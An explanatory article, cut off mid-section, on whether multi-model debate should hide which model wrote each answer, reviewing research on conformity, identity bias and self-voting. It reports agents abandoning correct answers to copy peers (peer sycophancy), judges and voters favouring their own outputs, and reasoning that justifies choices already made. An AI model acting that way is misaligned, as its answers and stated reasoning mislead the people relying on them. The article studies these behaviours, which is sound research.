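# Should multi-model deliberation hide which model said what?

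## What can models be told about one another when they deliberate?

Multi-model deliberation combines several language models to produce one answer. Each model answers a question, reads the others' answers and may revise its own, and then a vote or a judge decides the final answer. Each participant is called an agent, meaning a language model with its own prompt and answers. Researchers hope the agents will catch one another's mistakes. The designer of the procedure decides whether agents see only one another's answers or also see the name of the model that wrote each answer, a job title, a confidence figure or a tally of votes.

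One example is a medical question from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, that *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) used in its experiments. A seven-month-old boy who was recently in hospital with a gut infection still has watery diarrhoea, and his mother feeds him cow's-milk formula. Is the likely cause (A) fructose intolerance, (B) transient lactase deficiency, (C) magnesium deficiency or (D) regional enteritis? The right answer is B. Suppose four models from four developers answer the question, and two choose B, one chooses A and one chooses D.

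### Three procedures

In multi-agent debate, the four agents first answer separately and give their reasoning. Each then receives the question again with its own last response and the other three agents' responses, and writes a new response. After a fixed number of rounds, an aggregator (the program, model or person that combines the answers) takes the majority choice. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, ran two such rounds. Debate is meant to correct errors. For example, the agent that chose A may drop it after reading that the formula contains lactose.

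Researchers do not agree on what counts as debate. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies and found definitions that require a common final answer, others that do not, and one that has agents argue tit for tat before a judge. In most designs, though, every agent reads every other agent's full text and a vote ends the exchange. The reviewers think the field adopted this pattern "by convention rather than systematic comparison".

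Agents can also vote without discussion. Each answers without seeing the others' answers, and an aggregator counts the votes. This takes little compute, prevents agents from swaying one another, and is the natural baseline for debate. Wynn and colleagues compared debate with this kind of voting using GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, all small models by today's standards. For a trio with one of each, debate raised accuracy on MMLU from 57.8% to 63.4%. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, debate lowered accuracy in all ten groups tested, though several of the drops were within the noise expected from 100 questions and five runs.

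A panel of judges grades answers, or chooses between them, without having to answer the question itself. This suits essays, translations and code, where no two answers match word for word, so counting votes doesn't work. A judge may still have written one of the answers it is grading, in which case it matters whether the prompt reveals this.

### What the prompt can show

The prompt can include or omit each of six kinds of information. The first row of the table uses Choi and colleagues' wording, and the other rows are illustrations for the question about the infant.

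| Information | With it | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which answer is the reader's own | "This was your most recent opinion:" | "Agent Opinion 1:", with the answers in random order |
| The author's model | "Answer from a GPT model: A" | "Answer from an agent: A" |
| The author's role or credential | "Answer from the doctor: A" | "Answer from an agent: A" |
| The author's confidence | "A (90% sure)" | "A" |
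| The running vote count | "So far: B two, A one, D one" | No tally |
| A pseudonym that lasts over rounds | "Agent 2, who chose A last round, now chooses B" | "One agent chooses B" |

An identity label is any text that identifies whose answer the reader is seeing. Response anonymization removes these labels, usually while shuffling the order of the answers. Designers can remove some labels and leave others. In their debate prompt, Wynn and colleagues call the peers only "other agents" and name no models, but they ask the agent to examine its own solution alongside theirs, so it can tell which answer is its own.

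A model can use a peer's name to tell whether they belong to the same group only if it knows its own group. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, therefore stated the agent's model family in its prompt and put a family label beside each peer's answer. In other runs, the labels were "AI assistant" and "human participant", or "Group Blue" and "Group Green". The experimenters supplied the peers' answers, so they could change a label without changing the answer.

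Choi and colleagues gave some agents a persona, such as doctor, mathematician or programmer, through a line in the agent's own prompt. That line may change what the agent writes, but showing the persona to the agent's peers is a separate decision. A persona is weak evidence of expertise, because the "doctor" and the "programmer" in those runs were the same underlying model.

An agent that reads all three peer answers can count the votes, so a designer who wants to hide the count has to withhold some of the answers. One way is to pair each agent with a single peer, as Choi and colleagues did in their main experiments.

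Numbering can also mislead. "Agent Opinion 1" looks like a pseudonym, a stand-in name that lets the reader link messages from one author. But if the program reshuffles the order every round, the number only shows where the opinion appears in that round's list. With a real pseudonym, an agent could see that Agent 2 has already changed its answer twice and give its opinion less weight, without learning which model Agent 2 is.

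### Hidden from whom?

The program that runs the deliberation has to call each model by name, so it always knows which model wrote what. But authorship can be hidden from some readers (the other agents, the aggregator, the judge or the human overseer) and shown to others. For example, the agents in the infant case could debate without names while the aggregator gives extra weight to the model with the best record on medical questions. Wynn and colleagues suggest weighting contributions by confidence or credibility scores, which the agents would not need to see.

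The case for letting the overseer see more is fairly strong. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists six ways in which a company's own group of agents can fail. One is "conformity bias", in which the agents reinforce one another's errors and reach a false consensus. An overseer who sees only a final vote of four to none cannot tell whether four models reached the answer independently or one reached it and three copied it. The first-round answers, with names attached, would show which happened.

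### Words for influence

Conformity means changing one's answer to match a peer or a majority. Choi and colleagues measure it only where the agent and its peer disagreed in the previous round:

Conformity = P(agent's new answer = peer's last answer, given that their last answers differed)

Obstinacy is the corresponding probability that the agent repeats its own last answer. Conformity and obstinacy need not add up to one, because the agent can move to a third option. Conformity is not always a fault, because an agent that switches from A to B after reading a good argument also counts as conforming under this formula.

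Other studies define conformity differently. Soffer and colleagues count only moves to the wrong answer that the majority gave. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, ask one question a hundred times with and without a reported majority, and measure the change in how often the model picks the majority's option. A conformity of 30% in one paper is therefore not the same finding as a conformity of 30 percentage points in another.

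Peer sycophancy, a narrower term, means giving a peer's answer more weight than its content and the agent's own evidence justify. For example, in a transcript from Choi and colleagues, a Llama agent worked through the infant question and wrote that B was the correct choice. It then noted that the other agent had suspected lactose intolerance, and answered A. The peer's reasoning had pointed to lactose, which supports B, but its final answer was A, and the Llama agent copied that letter.

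Models are known to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, possibly because their training rewarded responses that people liked. Wynn and colleagues asked whether this sycophancy extends to other models. Agents most often dropped a right answer when no other agent shared it, and did so less often the more peers agreed with it. This pattern fits sycophancy, but it fits equally well with agents sensibly treating disagreement as a warning that they may be wrong.

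Self-preference occurs when a judge scores its own output above equally good output by others. An obstinate agent keeps its own answer but may not show this scoring bias. Herding is a fault in the group's votes, which stop being independent when later agents follow earlier choices they can see. Herding cannot occur in the first round if the four models answer the infant question simultaneously, but it can if they answer in turn and each sees the tally, even when every agent behaves reasonably.

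### Asch's lines

Many tests of conformity in models copy an experiment that the psychologist Solomon Asch describes in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). Students in groups of seven to nine said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. All but one student in each group worked for the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 trials those students all gave the same wrong answer. People judging alone erred less than 1% of the time. The 123 subjects who faced the false majority gave wrong answers 36.8% of the time on those trials, though about a quarter of them never gave in.

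One opponent had almost no effect, two had some, and three raised the error rate to 31.8%. Adding more made little further difference. A single partner who answered truthfully cut errors to a quarter of what they had been. Even a dissenter who was more wrong than the majority cut the error rate to 9%, so part of the reduction came from breaking the unanimity.

Later authors usually cite about 32% conformity, falling to about 5.5% with one ally. Soffer and colleagues attribute these figures to Asch's 1951 report, and Adetula, Adetula and colleagues give nearly the same pair in their textbook chapter, *Conformity*. The main effect has held up. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment in Bern and found 33% errors. The ally effect may not carry over to models, as Soffer and colleagues found that conformity barely changed when a correct ally had the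 same group label as the majority.

### Evidence or fitting in

Asch interviewed his subjects afterwards. Some who yielded had decided that they were wrong and the group was right. Others went along to avoid spoiling the results or to hide what they thought was a defect in themselves. Psychologists call the first informational influence, where people treat others' answers as evidence, and the second normative influence, where they want to fit in. The usual test, which *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* discusses and criticizes, compares people who answer aloud with people who answer in private after hearing the same majority. Yielding that disappears in private was probably an attempt to fit in.

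When Franzen and Mader paid people one Swiss franc for each right answer, errors fell from 33% to 25%. Wynn and colleagues tried a similar incentive on models, using a prompt that promised a payoff only for correct answers. The agents abandoned right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. This counts a little against the idea that they were knowingly giving up accuracy for agreement, but the models were only told about a payoff, not paid, and they may already have been trying to answer correctly.

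Rajasekaran and Vasileiou applied the distinction to six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They first had each model fill the blank in a sentence a hundred times to see which words it produced on its own. They then offered it a choice between two words, plus two fillers, and listed other "participants" who had all picked the word that the model chose less often when alone. With ten participants, models picked that word 49 percentage points more often on average if they had sometimes produced it unprompted. For words they had never produced, the increase was 30 points if the meaning was close to that of the word they produced most often, and zero if it was far off.

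They label the first case informational and the second closer to normative, without claiming that a model feels pressure. The second label looks doubtful. A near-synonym can be a good answer even if it never came up in a hundred tries, so following the group there may still be a response to evidence. An agent trying to fit in should also have moved at least somewhat towards the far words. On this test, the models followed the group only where its answer was already plausible. That is reassuring for questions with one obvious answer, but less so for hard ones, where several options look plausible.

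### Two intuitions about names

One intuition is that an argument should be judged on its content. The case for B in the infant question is no better for having come from a famous model. Names alone can also change a judgement. Asch mentions older studies in which people rated the same literary passage higher or lower depending on the author attached to it, though he also wondered whether the subjects were just giving the answers they thought the experimenter wanted. Choi and colleagues share this intuition and propose response anonymization as the remedy.

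The other intuition is that a source's track record is evidence, and discarding it makes answers worse. On MMLU, Wynn and colleagues measured accuracies of 82.6% for GPT-4o-mini alone and 34.0% for Mistral 7B. If each model's errors spread evenly over the three wrong options, a GPT-4o-mini vote favours its answer over any one rival by about 14 to 1. A Mistral vote favours its answer by about 1.5 to 1, and two independent Mistral votes for the same answer favour it by about 2.4 to 1. So if GPT-4o-mini votes for B and two Mistral agents vote for A, a reader who knows the models' names and records should choose B, while a reader who sees only three anonymous votes should choose A. In the experiment, the agents did not see one another's names, and the accuracy of a group with one GPT-4o-mini and two Mistral agents fell from 65.8% before debate to 58.8% after it. Names might not have prevented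 the fall, since the stronger agent would have had to use them well.

Identifying an argument's author is more useful when the model reading it can't check the argument itself. It adds little if the argument is a sum the model can redo. But if the question is whether gut infections cause lactase deficiency, and the model can't work out the answer, the author's track record may be the best evidence available.

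## What changes when an agent cannot tell its own answer from a peer's?

A debate prompt that names no models usually still shows an agent which answer is its own. Choi and colleagues tested what happens when the prompt hides this too, in a study that appeared at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference, in July 2026. They call the effect "identity bias", but in their main experiments identity means only whether an answer is the agent's own or a peer's. Every agent in a group was a copy of the same model, so no label could have identified a stronger or weaker model. The results are therefore direct evidence about phrases like "your most recent opinion", but only indirect evidence about model names.

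### Two prompts

Choi and colleagues had five copies of a model answer each question separately. Each copy then read its own answer and one other copy's, and answered again. They tested five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, all much weaker than the best models of late 2026: Qwen2.5 7B and 32B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-OSS-20B. The questions were 198 graduate-level science problems from GPQA, the 272 questions in MMLU's professional medicine section, 300 school maths problems from GSM8K, and 300 items from HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage.

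The standard prompt gave the agent's own response first, labelled as its own, and then the peer's, labelled as another agent's. The anonymized prompt listed both simply as opinions from agents, in random order. For cases where the two answers differed, the researchers subtracted obstinacy (repeating one's own answer) from conformity (moving to the peer's):

Δ = conformity − obstinacy

A positive Δ means agents moved to the peer's answer more often than they kept their own. That alone doesn't show bias, since an agent may already have had low confidence in its own answer. Choi and colleagues therefore built a mathematical model to separate an agent's beliefs from the effect of the labels.

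### Belief and weight

In the model, an agent holds some amount of belief, α, in each possible answer. To respond, it draws probabilities for the answers from a Dirichlet distribution (a standard way to generate random probabilities that sum to one) and picks an answer using those probabilities. On average, the chance of each answer is its share of the total belief, so an agent with belief 3 in one answer and 1 in another gives the first 75% of the time.

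Reading the two answers adds belief. The agent adds a weight w_self to the answer it gave before and a weight w_peer to the peer's answer. If Z is the total belief after these additions, then:

Conformity = (α_peer + w_peer) / Z

Obstinacy = (α_own + w_self) / Z

Δ = [(α_peer − α_own) + (w_peer − w_self)] / Z

Here α_peer and α_own are the agent's prior beliefs in the peer's answer and in its own answer. Their difference is the part of Δ that comes from belief. The difference between the weights is the identity bias.

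Suppose an agent answered B to the question about the infant with diarrhoea, with belief 3 in B and 1 in A, and its peer answered A. If the agent gives its own answer a weight of 1 and the peer's a weight of 3, both options end up with 4 out of 8. Conformity and obstinacy are both 0.5 and Δ is zero, although the agent was initially three times as confident in B. If the labels are hidden, the agent gives each answer a weight of 2. B then has 5 out of 8 and A has 3, so obstinacy is 0.625, conformity is 0.375 and Δ is −0.25.

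The Identity Bias Coefficient is the change in Δ between the two prompts:

IBC = Δ(standard) − Δ(anonymized) = (w_peer − w_self) / Z

In the example, the coefficient is 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25, which matches (3 − 1) / 8. A positive coefficient means the labels shifted the agent towards its peer's answer, and a negative one means they shifted it towards its own. The example also shows that Δ in the standard prompt is not enough to measure this bias, because it was zero for a clearly biased agent.

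The formula on the right also assumes that hiding the labels leaves the total weight unchanged. If each anonymous answer got a weight of 1, Δ would be −0.33 and the measured coefficient 0.33, even though the bias in the standard prompt would be the same. So the coefficient is best read as a difference in behaviour between two prompts, and less confidently as a measure of weights inside the agent.

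Choi and colleagues checked the model by fitting it to some of their results. For Qwen 7B on the medical questions, it gave a Δ of 0.452, compared with a measured 0.435. On GPQA, it gave 0.483, compared with 0.392. The model describes the behaviour reasonably well, but such a fit can't show that a language model keeps anything like these tallies.

### Most agents leaned towards the peer

The coefficient was positive in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and test.

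| Model | GPQA | Medicine | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B | 0.098 | 0.307 | 0.252 | 0.080 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.087 | −0.015 | 0.100 | −0.145 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.331 | 0.408 | 0.539 | 0.220 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.262 | 0.584 | 0.311 | 0.092 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.076 | 0.200 | 0.249 | 0.079 |

Removing the labels had the largest effect on Qwen 32B's answers to the medical questions. With labels, the model took the peer's answer in 80.0% of disagreements and kept its own in 19.2%. Without them, it took the peer's answer in 51.2% and kept its own in 48.8%, so Δ, the difference between the two rates, fell from 0.608 to 0.024. Both negative coefficients are for Mistral 7B, which held on to its own answers on the maths problems even with labels.

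Averaged over the five models, the coefficient was about 0.07 on the maths problems, 0.17 on GPQA and 0.3 on the other two tests. The maths figure may be low because a model can redo a school maths problem itself, so it has less need to rely on anyone's answer. But difficulty can't fully explain the differences, because GPQA is much harder than HellaSwag and shows a smaller effect.

Giving the copies different personas, such as doctor and programmer, lowered the coefficient on the medical questions in all three models tested. For Qwen 32B, it fell from 0.584 to 0.390.

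### A gap near zero proves little

Δ would collapse by symmetry whether or not anonymous agents respond to arguments rather than to their source. Choi and colleagues present the collapse as a sign that they do.

Suppose two copies of a model disagree, one answering A and the other B. Because the copies are identical, an agent is equally likely to have given either answer. With the labels removed and the order randomized, the prompt looks the same whichever answer was its own. Say the model picks B 90% of the time after reading both answers. This counts as 90% obstinacy when B was its own answer and 90% conformity when B was the peer's. The two cases average out, so Δ is zero.

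A model that always picks the right answer, one that flips a coin, and one that always picks whichever opinion comes first would also have a Δ near zero. A Δ near zero therefore shows that anonymization kept the agent from finding its own answer, but it is no evidence that the agent reasoned better. Choi and colleagues make the same point when they prove that the expected Δ is zero for identical agents.

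Symmetry does make the standard prompt's figures more convincing. Identical agents should have had a Δ of zero there too, unless something about the prompt favoured the peer, but the Δ was 0.608, far from zero.

If an agent cannot tell its own answer from a peer's, its Δ should be zero. Yet Llama 8B had an anonymized Δ of −0.157 on the medical questions, meaning that it stuck to its own answer more often than it moved, even though nothing in the prompt marked that answer. Mistral 7B had the same figure on the maths problems. This could be chance, but the size of the deviation suggests some unevenness in the procedure, perhaps in how the program extracted answers or paired agents. With 272 questions and five agents, there are 1,360 chances to disagree, and if a third of those were disagreements, the standard error would be roughly 0.05, about a third of the deviation. The deviation also inflates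 Llama's coefficient of 0.307, about half of which comes from the anonymized Δ.

### Label, position or wording?

The two prompts differ in more than their labels. In the standard prompt, the agent's own answer always comes first and the peer's always comes last, next to the instructions. The heading above the peer's answer also begins "Based on the following other agents' opinions", which a model trained to follow instructions could take as a request to change its answer. The coefficient combines the effects of the labels, the order and the heading. An experimenter could separate the effects by keeping the labels and shuffling the order.

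In *Who Convinced Whom*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) kept the text and its position fixed and changed only whether the prompt attributed it to the model reading it or to another agent. Models shifted their answers towards the text when it was labelled as their own, which is the opposite of what Choi and colleagues found. The shift in log-odds was 0.749 for Qwen3.5 9B, 1.086 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.302 for Gemma 4 E4B, which multiplies the odds of choosing that answer by about 2.1, 3.0 and 3.7 respectively.

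Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B, so a difference between models can't explain the reversal. A difference in method might, since Batra and colleagues read the model's preference directly from its output probabilities, while Choi and colleagues let agents write out their reasoning first. But the most likely explanation is that the words "your opinion" make an agent trust an answer more, and that something else in the standard prompt outweighed this effect.

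An agent that cannot tell which answer is its own may overreact to disagreement. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then gave it advice from a fictitious second model and let it answer again. The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the prompt displayed its first answer and 32.5% of the time when the prompt replaced that answer with "xx". This difference disappeared when the prompt attributed the displayed answer to another model, so the model kept its answer more often because the answer was presented as its own, not just because it was visible.

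Yet the same model gave too much weight to advice that contradicted it. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule would justify, while supporting advice moved it about the right amount. A model can therefore favour answers marked as its own and still yield too easily to disagreement. In a debate, both tendencies affect Δ, and the wording of the prompt may determine which has the larger effect.

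Hiding identity doesn't always weaken peers' influence. In *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (2026), which used a related coefficient, GPT agents moved strongly towards the average of their peers whether or not they could see identities. This suggests that the content of the peers' arguments was the main cause.

### Right answers lost and gained

Following a peer is harmful only if the peer is wrong, so Choi and colleagues measured harmful and helpful switches separately. Subversion is the chance that an agent with the right answer ends up wrong after reading a peer's wrong answer. Correction is the chance that an agent with a wrong answer ends up right after reading a peer's right answer. For Qwen 32B on the medical questions, anonymization cut subversion by 64.3% and correction by only 14.9%. Subversion also fell by a larger percentage than correction in most of the other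 combinations of model and question set.

Relative reductions can mislead here. An agent that relies less on its peer makes fewer harmful and helpful switches. If harmful switches were rarer to start with, the same percentage-point drop in both is a larger relative drop for the harmful ones.

In this case, though, the improvement looks real. Correction fell by 14.9%, which is at most 14.9 percentage points because the rate can't have started above 100%. Overall conformity fell by 28.8 points. If nearly every disagreement was between a right and a wrong answer, about half the agents in them started out right, so subversion must have fallen by roughly 43 points for the average drop to be 28.8. At least 14 more of every 100 agents facing a disagreement would then have ended up right. This is the paper's showcase example, so the typical gain is probably smaller.

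Some of these switches would have happened without a peer. The copies answered with a good deal of randomness, so an agent asked the same question twice may give a different answer. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) controls for this by having agents reconsider without seeing any peers. Choi and colleagues had no such control, but random switching should affect both of their prompts about equally because both contained the same kind of answers.

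They also offer transcripts as evidence. In the infant case, the Llama agent that gave up the right answer under the standard prompt kept it under the anonymized one, and wrote that the lactase deficiency explanation fitted the symptoms better. Such passages are weak evidence about what drove the choice. Batra and colleagues made agents answer immediately after reading their peers' messages, before writing any reasoning. Among Qwen agents that went on to change their answer, 65.4% already gave the new answer at that point, compared with 22.3% when agents reconsidered alone. Much of the reasoning that follows a peer's message may therefore justify a choice the agent has already made.

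### More rounds and more peers

In an appendix, Choi and colleagues extended the debate to a second round, and the coefficient went up. They conclude that the bias compounds. That may be right, but the labelled and anonymous groups are harder to compare in the second round, because they have already changed their answers in different ways and no longer have the same disagreements.

The main text and the appendix are inconsistent about the effect of extra peers. According to the main text, identity bias can compound as the number of peers grows. But in the appendix, Qwen 7B agents had a lower coefficient on every test when they faced four disagreeing peers than when they faced one.

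A lower coefficient doesn't mean that an agent resists a group better than it resists a single peer. When the agent with belief 3 in B and 1 in A faces four peers who all say A instead of one, its conformity rises from 0.5 to 0.76, given a weight of 1 for itself and 3 for each peer. Without labels, the same total weight is spread equally over the five answers, and conformity is still 0.67. The coefficient falls from 0.25 to 0.19 because four opposing answers move the agent far toward A even without labels, so the labels add less.

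### Accuracy barely changed

Choi and colleagues found that making agents anonymous left accuracy largely unchanged for Qwen 7B, Qwen 32B and GPT-OSS-20B across all four tests, although groups might be expected to score higher if their agents lose fewer right answers. The improvement worked out above for Qwen 32B would affect only the questions on which agents disagreed, and the final vote on those often comes out the same either way.

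They also looked at five GPQA questions on which anonymization seemed to hurt. In each, a Llama agent started with the right answer and kept it after the standard debate, but not after the anonymous one. In four of the five anonymous debates, the agent weighed the responses evenly and settled on a wrong answer. In the fifth, it wrote at length and never gave a final answer. These cases were chosen for their outcome, so they can't show how common this is, but they do show that treating responses equally can make an agent lose a right answer as well as help it keep one.

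A smaller test on a different task also found no clear effect. *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026) had one Claude 4 Sonnet agent propose ways to clean a data table and another criticize them, using either neutral labels or the role labels "Generator" and "Critic". Over 50 tasks, 89.8% of table cells were correct with neutral labels and 91.5% with role labels, a difference well within chance. The tone did change, however. Critics softened their objections when the other agent was labeled "Generator", but rejected faulty steps outright when the labels were neutral.

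### Why the average stays put

Choi and colleagues argue that no accuracy gain should have been expected. Their argument rests on the martingale, a random quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Choi, Zhu and Li first applied it to debate in *Debate or Vote* (2025), and their later study added identity weights.

Let S be an agent's total belief before it reads anything, and let p be the share of that belief in the right answer. The agent reads its own answer and those of its peers, which together add a total weight of W. If all the agents are identical, each answer is right with probability p, so the expected weight added to the right answer is W × p. Then:

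Expected new share = (S × p + W × p) / (S + W) = p

Suppose the agent with belief 3 in B and 1 in A has a peer with the same beliefs. B is right, so each answers correctly with probability p = 0.75. The agent gives each of the two answers a weight of 2. There is a 56.25% chance that both answers are B, which raises the agent's belief in B to 7/8. There is a 37.5% chance that only one is B, which gives 5/8, and a 6.25% chance that neither is, which gives 3/8. The agent's average belief in B is still 0.75. Weights of 1 and 3 change the results when only one answer is B, but the average stays the same. Labels affect whose answer an agent follows, but a copy is right just as often as the original, so on average it makes no difference which one the agent follows.

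Debate can make a group's majority vote less accurate even when each agent's average accuracy stays the same. If five independent agents are each right 75% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time. If debate leads four of them to copy the fifth, the majority is right only 75% of the time, though each agent is as accurate as before.

The experiments in *Debate or Vote* fit this theory. Over seven tests, a plain majority vote among five Qwen 7B agents averaged 76.9% accuracy, compared with 73.8% for the best form of debate and 72.1% for a single agent. The ranking was the same with Llama 8B. On most tests, agents' average accuracy changed little from round to round, as the theory predicts.

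A fair game, in which average accuracy stays flat across rounds, is a good approximation for several of these tests and a poor one for others. On formal logic, the average accuracy of the Qwen agents fell in every round, from 49.4% in round one to 40.5% in round five. On arithmetic, the published figures start at 54.0% in round one, while a Qwen agent working alone scored 81.4%. This gap suggests that round one is the first in which agents had read one another's answers. If so, most of the loss in accuracy came before the flat stretch began.

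### What the argument assumes

The model treats each answer as a vote and ignores the quality of arguments, so it can't describe an agent that reads a bad argument and rejects it. The case for anonymization, however, is that agents should judge content. If hiding the labels made them much better at that, accuracy should have risen. The model also implies that anonymization lowers subversion and correction by the same number of percentage points, which the Qwen 32B figures appear to contradict.

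Other researchers have described ways for debate to do better than a fair game. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a term for the agent's private critique of what it reads, and shows that average belief drifts towards the truth if the critique tends to be right. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) get a similar drift in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* when right answers tend to carry more weight than wrong ones. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale result with a theory from Hu and colleagues, in which debate can outperform a majority vote if at least one response points strongly to the truth. All of these require something that favours right answers over wrong ones, and removing the words "your" and "other agents" does not provide it.

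The guarantee also depends on which agents read one another, because the proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition in every round. If each agent reads only some of the others, their beliefs soon diverge and the condition can fail, as Choi and colleagues show in *Debate or Vote* for agents arranged in a ring. Their later study gave each agent a single peer, so the guarantee strictly covers only the first exchange in that study.

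For a panel of different models, the main problem is the assumption that all agents share one distribution of answers. GPT-4o-mini and Mistral 7B don't, since they scored 82.6% and 34.0% on MMLU in the experiments by Wynn and colleagues. The table below shows a hypothetical debate between the two models, with those scores as their beliefs in the right answer. Each starts with a total belief of 4 and adds a total weight of 4.

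| How each agent weights the two answers | GPT-4o-mini | Mistral 7B | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before debate | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| 2 for each answer | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| 1 for its own, 3 for its peer's | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 3 for GPT-4o-mini's, 1 for Mistral's | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

If both agents lean towards their peer's answer, average accuracy stays the same, because the weaker model gains as much as the stronger one loses. The average rises only when both give more weight to the more accurate model, which requires some clue about which model that is. It would fall if they favoured the weaker one. The finding that accuracy barely changed therefore reasonably suggests that hiding "yours" and "theirs" does little harm. It doesn't show whether hiding model names is also harmless, because there was no information for names to convey in the experiment.

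*Debate or Vote* extends the proof to agents with different beliefs by tracking the group's average belief. That average stays constant if every agent reads every other and all have the same total belief. However, the extension counts all votes equally, so it doesn't cover agents that know whom to trust.

### Anonymity next to other design choices

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) compared anonymity with other features of a debate. Three GPT-5.5 Chat agents, acting as a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, judged whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. They gave separate verdicts, read one another's arguments and then gave final verdicts, which a fixed rule combined. Anonymity changed accuracy by at most one to two percentage points on the three datasets where Ji tested it.

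Seeing the earlier discussion affected the panel's accuracy more than anonymity did. On WiCE, a set of claims from Wikipedia, the panel was right 83.6% of the time when agents saw the full history of the previous round and 78.8% of the time when they did not. That 4.8-point difference is more than twice the largest effect of anonymity.

Speaking order also affected the results. Ji ran all six possible orders on six datasets, and the gap between the best and the worst ranged from 1.6 points to 8.0. The first speaker tended to pull the panel towards its own leaning, so panels that began with the skeptic rejected more claims. Comparing these gaps with the effect of anonymity is a little unfair, because the best and worst of six runs will differ somewhat by chance. On RAGTruth, a set of machine-written answers that may contain invented facts, the gap was 1.6 points, about the same as the effect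 of anonymity.

Since one model played all three roles, the labels that Ji removed carried no information about accuracy. The agents also made many of the same mistakes, and their second-round arguments added little new. Under those conditions, showing or hiding names could not have improved the panel's verdicts much.

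## Does naming the model change whom agents follow?

On a panel of different models, showing model names might help agents decide whom to trust, or it might lead them to favour themselves and similar models.

### Real names in a vote

*Beyond the Strongest LLM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a panel of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 198 GPQA questions. At each step, an agent either submits a new answer or votes for an existing one, which may be its own. A new answer cancels all earlier votes so that the other agents can reconsider. Once all four have voted, the answer with the most votes wins, and the agent that submitted it writes the final response. Voters saw pseudonyms such as "agent1" in the default run and real model names in the comparison run. The running vote count was hidden in both runs, so it can't explain any difference between them.

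With real names, GPT-5 voted for its own answer 88.4% of the time, up from 81.0%. Its answer won on 40.9% of the questions, up from 29.8%, while Claude and Grok won less often. Ties rose from 14.1% to 23.2%. Tian and colleagues report no significance test. If we treat the two runs as independent samples of 198 questions, each change is slightly more than two standard errors, so they are probably real but could be due to chance.

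GPT-5 chose its own answer 81% of the time even under pseudonyms. A pseudonym hides only the model's name, so an agent can still recognize an answer it has just worked out. The procedure also encourages self-voting, because an agent persuaded by a peer can submit a revised answer and vote for that instead of voting for the peer. When agents agree, an agent loses nothing by voting for itself. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored about 85% when working alone, so all three should have had the same right answer on more than half the questions.

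Agents can tie without disagreeing, because they vote for an agent's answer rather than for option A or B. Two agents that both chose A can tie if each votes for itself. Of the 46 ties under real names, 43 involved at least two self-voters, compared with 22 of about 28 under pseudonyms. Some of these ties may not have affected which option the group chose.

Ties may also explain part of GPT-5's success. The program breaks ties by the order in which the designer listed the agents, which Tian and colleagues do not report. When names were shown, GPT-5 won about 22 more questions and there were 18 more ties than when names were hidden. If GPT-5 was near the top of the list, the tie-break could account for much of its gain. The other models may also have voted for GPT-5 because of its name, but the published figures don't separate these explanations.

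Tian and colleagues also do not report accuracy with and without names. They report only that the voting procedure scored 87.4% overall, compared with 85.9% for Gemini alone, a difference well within chance. Showing names could have raised or lowered accuracy. GPT-5 scored 84.8% alone, slightly below Grok and Gemini, so its accuracy did not justify extra wins at their expense. Extra wins at the expense of Claude, which scored 68.2%, should have helped. The case against names in this experiment therefore rests on self-voting and ties, with no evidence that the answers got worse.

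### Groups that split along their labels

Four models with four different names can't split into camps by name. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied larger groups in which several agents share a name. They ran 9, 12 or 25 agents from three, four or five families of small open-weight models, which anyone can download: Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and, in the largest groups, GLM.

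The agents played two games. In Leader Election, each agent votes for a leader every round and sends its vote and a short message to two peers of its choice. The group succeeds if at least 75% of its members back one candidate within 20 rounds. In Exclusion, agents vote on whom to remove. Each removal needs about two thirds of the votes, and the group must shrink to the size of its smallest family before time runs out. Neither game has a right answer or rewards agents for helping their own family.

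Del Giudice and colleagues always showed agents pseudonyms such as "agent_3". They varied the label beside each pseudonym: no label, the model's true family name, a false family name, or a colour such as teal or coral. Each agent's prompt also stated that agent's own label.

To look for camps, the researchers drew a network of the agents in each run, which they call the agreement graph. The link from agent i to agent j has this weight:

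Weight(i → j) = times j's next vote matched the vote i had sent ÷ times i sent j its vote

Suppose agent 1 sends its vote to agent 9 in four rounds, and agent 9 casts the same vote in the next round three times. The link from agent 1 to agent 9 then has a weight of 0.75. A standard algorithm groups the agents into clusters with many internal matches, using the number of matches instead of the rate. Adjusted mutual information then measures how well these clusters agree with the labels. It is about 0 if they overlap no more than expected by chance, and 1 if they coincide.

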